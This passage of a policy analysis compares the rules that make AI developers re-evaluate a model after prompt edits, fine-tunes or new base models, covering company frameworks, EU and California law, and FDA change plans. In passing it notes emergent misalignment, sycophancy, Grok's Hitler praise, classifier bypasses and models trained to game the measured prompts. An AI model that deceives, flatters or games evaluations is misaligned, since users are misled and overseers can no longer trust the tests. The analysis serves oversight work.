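OpenAI explains how it applies these duties in a document that OpenAI (2026) announced on May 28. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, further training that materially changes a model's capabilities could require a new report, as could a riskier use of the model or a serious incident. Every six months the company also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not do so if any of these conditions holds:

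- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

The first condition is narrower than the Code's wording, which also mentions a model's propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do). A model that became more deceptive, with no change in ability, would count as changed under the Code but not under OpenAI's summary of it. The second condition saves work on a model that is about to be replaced, but customers may keep using the old model for many months.

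Companies that modify someone else's model come under a different rule. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that such a company becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. The figure is only indicative. It also does not tell the original developer when to evaluate again, since the guidelines treat that developer's later training as part of the same model's life, with its duties continuing throughout. (Abraham and Bucknall connect the figure with Article 25 of the Act, but that article concerns high-risk systems.)

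A third is a very high threshold if the concern is safety. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the learned numbers in a model) for every token of text. Suppose that a company fine-tunes a model of 100 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, about the number of examples that produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (6,000 × 500) = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

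If training the original model took 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, the guideline's one-third threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The company could repeat its fine-tune 1.8 million times before reaching that threshold. The guideline is a reasonable way to spare small companies the paperwork of a model developer, but a fine-tune far below the threshold can still ruin a model's safety training.

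California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The Act does not define that phrase, but each large developer must explain in a published framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to qualify. Like the rules for DNA laboratories, the Act leaves this decision to the organization it regulates, although the public can at least read the criteria.

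The criteria may not be very informative. OpenAI also uses its governance framework to meet the Californian law, but the framework's conditions for updating a report apply to models subject to the EU Act, and it gives no separate test for a substantial modification in California. Under the framework, OpenAI may run lighter evaluations from time to time when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed.

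### Three triggers with different duties

Abraham and Bucknall propose to replace phrases such as "material change" with three triggers, each leading to a different duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full |
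| Drift | A measurable change in the answers to a large set of prompts, such as a shift in their meaning or in how often they follow a required format | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, tokenizer or computing budget for each answer | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The proposal's main advantage over the companies' policies is that it can require a full evaluation when a model's refusals change, even if the model has learned nothing new. It also covers parts of a product other than the model's weights. For example, a developer would have to disclose a new instruction in the system prompt whether or not it expected the instruction to matter.

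The proposal is still far from a rule that a regulator could enforce. Abraham and Bucknall call the numerical thresholds illustrative, but their descriptions of the triggers contain no numbers. Someone would have to decide how many percentage points count as a significant change in refusals and how large a test must be to detect it. With a margin of one percentage point, a test of 1,000 requests can easily be inconclusive, and Abraham and Bucknall do not say what should happen then. They also leave open the question of which behaviours matter most, and rightly treat it as a value judgement.

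Developers could also train their models to do well on the measured prompts while behaviour elsewhere gets worse. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this and suggest changing the benchmarks regularly or giving qualified outsiders a private set. They expect these measures to reduce the problem but not remove it.

A less visible gap is that the list of components omits the weights, presumably because the other two triggers are meant to cover them. If a developer fine-tunes a model and the measured changes stay below both thresholds, it does not even have to record the fine-tuning. Adding the weights to the list would close the gap with almost no extra work, since a developer already knows when it has trained a model.

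The duties also leave a gap. A component change only has to be recorded, and the record does not show whether the model's refusals have changed. In July 2025, the instructions that made Grok praise Hitler were live for 16 hours. If the developer had a week to disclose them, the harm would have been over before the entry appeared, and the capability trigger would have applied only if someone had run the safety test that day. It would be better to require a short automated test before releasing any component change, and a full evaluation only for changes that fail it.

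Changes to open-weight models are even harder to track. Anyone can download and alter these models, so the original developer cannot report every change. Abraham and Bucknall leave this problem for later work.

### Approving changes in advance

American regulators of medical devices have tried a different approach, in which the manufacturer describes its future updates before making them. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority for this in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application, provided that it follows the plan. The plan has three parts:

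1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update, including the score that a new version must reach.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

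In a hypothetical example from the FDA, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under an agreed plan, the manufacturer will retrain it on new data to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies. An update that does this and passes the agreed tests needs no new application. If the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes before it begins, the manufacturer cannot advertise or enable that feature under the same plan, even if the new version is better in every respect. Predicting instability is a new use, and doctors would act on a prediction differently than on an alarm.

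Much of this depends on the device having one narrow job. The regulator can list what the software should detect and check its answers against what happened to patients. No such list exists for a general-purpose model, and a change in one area can affect another. Fine-tuning on insecure code altered GPT-4o's answers to questions about humans and AI, which nobody planning a coding update would have thought to test. A developer whose plan specified "further training to improve programming" would therefore be promising much more than anyone could check. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculated provable limits on the weights for small networks. Such limits would solve part of this problem, but they do not yet work for large models.

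Some parts of an AI product are narrow enough for such a plan. A safety classifier is a good candidate because it has a single task, and it needs frequent changes because attackers keep finding new methods. In plans that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, dating from 2024, the company expected to update its classifiers regularly, and to retrain and test them quickly when someone found a new way round them. An invented plan for such a classifier might look like this:

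| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Modifications allowed | Retraining on newly discovered attacks, with the same categories of forbidden content |
| Protocol | Run a private set of 5,000 attacks and 20,000 harmless requests. The share of attacks let through may rise by at most 0.5 points over a fixed baseline version, and the share of harmless requests blocked by at most 0.2 points |
| Impact assessment | More blocking may drive away legitimate biologists, and attackers may learn from which requests still succeed |
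| Outside the plan | Removing a category, changing the main model, or letting the classifier's output train the main model |

Under this plan, the developer could release a retrained classifier the same day it passed. Replacing the main model would end the approval, even if the classifier were unchanged, because the new model might phrase dangerous answers in ways the classifier had never encountered.

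A plan also relies on the procedure for making updates staying the same. Pu and colleagues argue that when AI systems revise their own methods of improvement, the evaluations and safeguards for later updates need reassessment too. If a developer let an AI agent choose the training examples that staff had previously chosen, the plan would need a new review before the next update, even if that update looked ordinary.

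For the main model, a list of changes that end an approval may be more practical than a list of changes the approval allows. OpenAI already has to do something similar when it accepts a model's risks, by recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting them might no longer hold. A condition could be specific, such as the model gaining access to laboratory equipment or its refusal rate on a named test falling below 98 per cent. The list can't include effects that nobody has foreseen, so it works only alongside regular testing.

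### Three changes under each rule

The following table applies the rules to three hypothetical changes to a frontier model. In the first, the developer edits the system prompt so that a chatbot matches the user's tone. In the second, the developer fine-tunes the model on 6,000 examples, which adds no dangerous ability but might weaken refusals. In the third, the developer trains a new, more capable base model from scratch.

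| Rule | Edited system prompt | Small fine-tune | New base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | No new analysis; report it later if it alters a described safeguard in a noteworthy way | The same | Separate analysis if significantly more capable, otherwise the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Nothing, unless it makes earlier reports inapplicable | Nothing, unless capability rises unexpectedly | Full set of capability tests |
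| Google DeepMind's framework | No specific rule | Quick capability check | Full assessment before external release |
| EU Act, if part of a high-risk system | New assessment if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | The same | The same, and much more likely |
| EU Code of Practice | New report only if it undermines the case for accepting the risk | The same | New report |
| Commission's one-third guideline, for an outside company | Nothing, since it uses no training compute | Nothing | Not relevant, since the company is already the provider of its own model |
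| California's SB 53 | Depends on the developer's criteria, probably nothing | Depends on the developer's criteria | Transparency report |
| Abraham and Bucknall's proposal | Recorded disclosure | New documentation or a full evaluation, but only if the tests detect a change | Full evaluation, if capability shifts past the threshold |
| FDA plan, if part of a medical device | No new application if the plan covers it and it passes | The same | New application, almost certainly |

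Every rule that applies to the new base model would probably lead to some kind of assessment. Most of the rules either don't cover the prompt edit and the fine-tune or depend on the developer's judgement of its own change. Yet changes of this size caused several of the recorded failures in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The instruction to match the user's tone is similar to one of the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in July 2025. Only Abraham and Bucknall's proposal would definitely have required xAI to disclose that line, and it would not have required a test.

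The companies could fairly reply that their frameworks are about catastrophes and that they run many other tests before an update. OpenAI, for example, ran safety tests on the sycophantic GPT-4o. But a company can change its internal tests without telling anyone. Publishing the trigger for a new evaluation lets outsiders hold the company to it.

### The cost of testing too often

Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. According to its record of policy changes, the three-month schedule forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones and better methods. One round in 2024 finished three days late because staff were still improving how they drew out the model's abilities, a delay the company judged to have posed minimal risk. Anthropic has an interest in fewer deadlines, but its explanation is plausible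 because a hurried test can fail to draw out a dangerous ability and make the model look safe.

The same problem limits what regulators can reasonably demand. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI's assessment of the 2026 rewrite, concludes that honesty about constraints is, on balance, better than commitments that a company will not follow in practice. This also applies to triggers, although a company could use the argument to excuse almost any retreat. When a company missed a trigger by three days and openly reported it, the public still learned more than it would have from a promise to use good judgement.

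Automatic tests take little effort to run, but responding to their alarms can take a lot of work. A test that gives a false alarm once in a thousand checks will give about nine a year if an auditor runs it every hour. If each alarm required a two-week evaluation, evaluators would spend more than four months a year on false alarms. Repeating the check after each alarm would remove nearly all of these false alarms and take only a few more requests, provided that the errors in the two checks were independent.

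Developers can keep the work manageable by running a quick test on every change and a full evaluation only on the doubtful ones. A developer might make 200 changes a year, of which five make the model less safe. Evaluating all 200 in full would be impossible for most teams. If a quick test catches four of the five harmful changes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 195, the developer has about 14 full evaluations to do and misses one harmful change. A scheduled evaluation every six months would give the developer another chance to find that change, on average about three months after its release, so scheduled evaluations are worth keeping even when other triggers exist. OpenAI's framework takes a similar approach to evaluating capability, with automated tests for every covered model and deeper studies when its advisory group wants more evidence.

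Delaying a change is most harmful when the change fixes a safety problem. If OpenAI had needed a two-week evaluation before it could withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o, hundreds of millions of people would have had the faulty version for those two weeks.

Restoring a model version that has already passed an evaluation should not require another evaluation, as long as the developer also restores the prompt, classifiers and other settings used with it. An old model with a new classifier may be an untested combination. New fixes are harder to exempt, because a developer could describe almost any update as a safety improvement, and because a stricter filter can also cause harm. For example, a classifier that blocks every conversation about suicide will also block people who are looking for help.

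An emergency exemption could let a developer release a repair immediately and complete the evaluation by a deadline, perhaps within seven days. The developer would run a short test on harmful and harmless requests before release, and record the fault, the change and the time of release. If it missed the deadline, it would have to return to the last evaluated version that did not have the fault, or withdraw the affected feature until the evaluation was complete.
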